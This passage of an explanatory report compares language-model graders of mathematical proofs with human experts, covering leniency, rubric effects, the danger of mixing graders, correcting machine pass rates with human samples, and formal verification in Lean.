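Missed errors greatly affect the rigor rate. The last column below gives the number of solutions in which the grader accepted every step, calculated from the published rates for whole solutions. The human annotators passed 42 of the 200 solutions (21%).

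| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Balanced accuracy | Solutions passed, of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 46 (23%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 49 (25%) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 69 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 106 (53%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 173 (87%) |

GPT-5's total is close to the human one partly because its mistakes cancel out. It rejected 6 of the 42 correct solutions and passed 10 of the 158 flawed ones. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but sometimes for the wrong reason. When asked for the first faulty step, it named the right one in only 63% of the flawed solutions.

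These error rates apply only to similar material. Llama scored 58 out of 100 on ProcessBench, an older and easier test of finding the first error, but 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. Error rates also depend on which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught the smallest share of errors in its own. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may simply be subtler. Either way, using Gemini to compare the two models would favor Gemini.

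Giving a grader more time to reason helped more than asking it repeatedly. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, from low to high, its score rose from 59.7 to 70.9 on a 100-point scale that penalizes an imbalance between the two shares. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort judgments made almost no difference.

### Newer graders and university proofs

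Later studies found that graders had improved but were still unreliable on hard proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models are at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones on competition proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judge the same proof repeatedly. With better-suited prompts, the open model Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Research-level proofs are harder. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), graders based on GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones. A stricter step-by-step checker blocked the invalid steps those graders had missed and verified 8 of 11 valid proofs (95% interval for the rate, 43% to 90%).

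The largest comparison of machine graders with experts is *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), which covers 272 problems from ten university subjects. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts scored them from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows minor gaps in the exposition. Seven language models then scored the same proofs. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the other columns.

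| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs wrongly passed | Sound proofs wrongly failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | About 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | About 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts' pass rate, but its verdict is wrong on about 21% of the proofs. It wrongly passes 13% of all proofs and wrongly fails 8%, and these errors partly cancel in the pass rate. A machine grader's pass rate can therefore look right even when many of its verdicts are wrong, and the balance between the two errors may shift on another set of proofs.

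The errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts, who accepted routine steps that the models marked down for missing detail. Two of the seven graders also tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, so a prompting method could score higher just because its proofs use more of it.

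More detailed instructions may not help. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had not used that rubric, so the correlation should have fallen further if GPT-5.2 Pro had followed it closely. The small change suggests that the extra rule had little effect on its scores.

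Machine graders can also be too harsh, so a team can't assume without checking that its grader is lenient. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared a grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem. On the last part, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric item for the quality of the solution 93% of the time, but the machine agreed with either group only 33% of the time. It often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

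### How a rubric can mislead a weak grader

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that a detailed rubric can lead weaker models to give credit for steps that a proof mentions but never proves. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They then tested language models as graders, with and without the official marking scheme and a reference solution.

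These materials helped on average, but they made three smaller models less accurate. The table gives the average distance from the human grade, in points.

| Grader | Without rubric | With rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 |

One flawed solution defines the wrong graph and then applies Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to it. The experts gave the solution 0. Without the rubric, GPT-5 Mini gave it 0.75 on average over 16 attempts and pointed out that the later argument relied on the faulty graph. With the rubric, the model gave it 5.62. It still rejected the definition but awarded partial credit for using Hall's theorem, because the rubric listed that as a separate item.

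When grading another solution without a rubric, GPT-5 Mini flagged an inequality as "asserted without clear derivation". With the rubric, it described the same inequality as "clear and valid" and gave the proof full marks on every attempt, although the experts had given it a score of 1. Ospanov and colleagues chose these examples because the gaps were among the largest, so the examples show how the failure happens but not how often.

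One of the team's own examples suggests that larger models also have this problem, although the team concludes that they do not. Given the rubric, Gemini 3 Pro rejected the faulty graph in a solution to the same problem but awarded full credit for the two later items. Its majority grade was 6, and the experts' was 0. Its 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, so voting could not correct errors like this one. It worked better to have the model write the best case for each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge how strong each case was, which reduced Gemini's average error from 1.66 points to 1.28.

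The all-steps rule gives a rigor rating some protection, since a chain with a false definition fails even if the grader accepts every later step. But a grader given a list of expected steps may still accept an unproved claim because it is on the list. Researchers can test for this by grading some chains with and without the list.

### Why graders should not be mixed

Machine graders can have different standards, which matters if a team switches graders partway through a study. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, needed to grade about 7,200 proofs from five versions of a small model. They first checked how closely the grades from three machine graders correlated with human grades on 90 proofs.

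| Grader | Correlation with human grades |
| --- | --- |
| Nemotron (a small open model), one attempt | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, average of five attempts | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.766 |
| Average of all three models | 0.803 |

Averaging helped, but correlation can't detect a consistently generous grader, because adding the same amount to every grade doesn't change the correlation. On a scale from 0 to 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is twice the 0.17-point gain that Mahdavi and colleagues report for their main training method. Using one Gemini version to grade the old model and the other to grade the new one would have had a larger effect than the training. They therefore warn that comparisons that mix graders are invalid, and they used the same three graders for every model.

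The check on the 90 proofs also missed a serious fault in Nemotron's grading, because none of those proofs was empty. The models later had to grade some outputs that contained no mathematics, only the problem repeated for tens of thousands of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave these 0, but Nemotron gave them 7 on all five attempts, and in one case praised a "perfect solution".

The team added a rule that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade alone when Nemotron's is the highest and the three grades differ by at least four points. The rule applied to 53 outputs, 25 of them from one version of the model. Without it, Nemotron's error would have favored that version. A check against human verdicts should therefore cover outputs from every method being compared, even the broken ones.

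### Using people to correct the machine's rate

A machine grader can save a team work even if the team can't fully trust it. The machine grades every chain, people grade a random sample without seeing its verdicts, and the team uses the human verdicts to correct the rate calculated from the machine's grades.

Suppose a method produces 5,000 chains and the machine passes 80% of them. People then grade 100 chosen at random.

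| | Machine passes | Machine fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **People pass** | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| **People fail** | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

People passed 68 of the 84 chains that the machine had passed (81%) and 4 of the 16 that it had failed (25%). Weighting these rates by the machine's verdicts on all 5,000 chains gives

0.80 × 68/84 + 0.20 × 4/16 = 0.70.

The corrected rigor rate is 70%. The human sample alone gives 72%, which is slightly too high because the sample happened to contain a higher share of chains the machine had passed (84%) than the full set does (80%).

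The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 9 for the human verdicts alone. Grading 5,000 chains by machine narrows the margin so little because the machine's verdicts differ from the raters' on 20 of the 100 chains. If they differed on only six, the margin would be just under 5 points, and human raters would need to grade about 350 chains to match it without the machine. Both rates of disagreement are realistic. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro's verdicts differed from the experts' on about 18% of the university proofs in *QEDBENCH*, and that GPT-5's differed from the annotators' on 8% of the solutions in *Hard2Verify*.

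The human sample has to include chains that the machine passed. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using machine graders to flag possible problems for human review, which makes sense for marking students' work. But if people checked only the failed chains in the example, they would never find the 16 bad chains that the machine passed, and the corrected rate could only go up.

When comparing two prompting methods, a team should have human raters grade a sample from each and correct the machine's two rates separately, since the machine may be more lenient toward one method. This correction is based on errors the models actually make rather than planted ones. However, it corrects the machine's rates only to the raters' standard, so errors the raters miss will also be missing from the corrected rates.

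A machine grader can also leave difficult cases unjudged. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and certifies it only if language models accept them. On a set of competition problems, the share of correct answers was 46 percentage points higher among certified answers than among all answers, but the system certified only 21% of attempts. This may help someone who wants a few reliable answers, but it can't provide a rigor rate, because the certified chains are not a random sample. The certified chains may not be rigorous either. Across the tests, 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key, but other language models accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified chains.

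### Formal proof

With a formal proof, no grader has to judge whether each step follows. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks every inference against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any inference fails. A gap that a tired rater would overlook, such as a missing case, stops the proof from passing.

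Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose someone wants to prove that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect, but writes a definition that counts the number itself among its divisors. Under that definition no number greater than 1 is perfect, because 1 and the number itself add up to more than the number. Lean would accept a very short proof in which every step is valid, but the theorem would not be about perfect numbers.

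This check is usually far less work than reading the proof. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on November 20, 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. People can confirm what the proof establishes without reading all those lines, by comparing the few lines that state the hypothesis, and the definitions they use, with the original conjecture.

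Much AI-written mathematics still comes without a formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but the proof checker Lean would reject a proof that depended on one. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. People or machine graders have to read the arguments in the remaining manuscripts, roughly 400 in all.

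Gonzalez and colleagues point out that formal proofs guarantee correctness but take so much work to prepare that datasets of them stay small. The amount of work is probably falling, since models now write much of the code. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes one intermediate method, which rewrites an ordinary proof as separate modules and checks each of them. This makes the structure of the argument explicit but does not guarantee correctness as Lean does.

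### Why ordinary questions are different

Formal proofs can't settle most of the questions in ScienceQA, StrategyQA and BoolQ, because someone still has to find out whether the premises are true. Lean can check that if no mollusk has a backbone and an octopus is a mollusk, then an octopus has no backbone. But it takes the premises as given, so it would also accept a proof that toasters are time-travel devices, given the premises that toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device.

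Someone also has to translate the question and the chain into formal language, which is difficult because everyday words rarely have exact definitions. Yang and colleagues used a symbolic reasoning engine on these three datasets, and it could run fewer than half of the translated steps. Even a translation that runs may have changed the meaning.

Many good everyday arguments also make their conclusions only likely, such as the argument that Taco Bell gets more visitors than Roy Rogers because it has more restaurants. To make that argument valid, a translator would have to add the premise that having more restaurants always means getting more visitors, which is false. Changing "always" to "usually" would make the premise true, but a person would still have to decide whether a probable conclusion is good enough.

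Software can check parts of such chains, especially the arithmetic. In the museum example, a calculator can confirm that two adults and three children pay 31 euros on a weekday, but it can't detect whether the chain omits the weekend charge. The SR-FoT error analysis suggests that people would still have much to check. Wan and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers and found that in 86 of them the fault was in one of the two premises, which a proof checker would have accepted.
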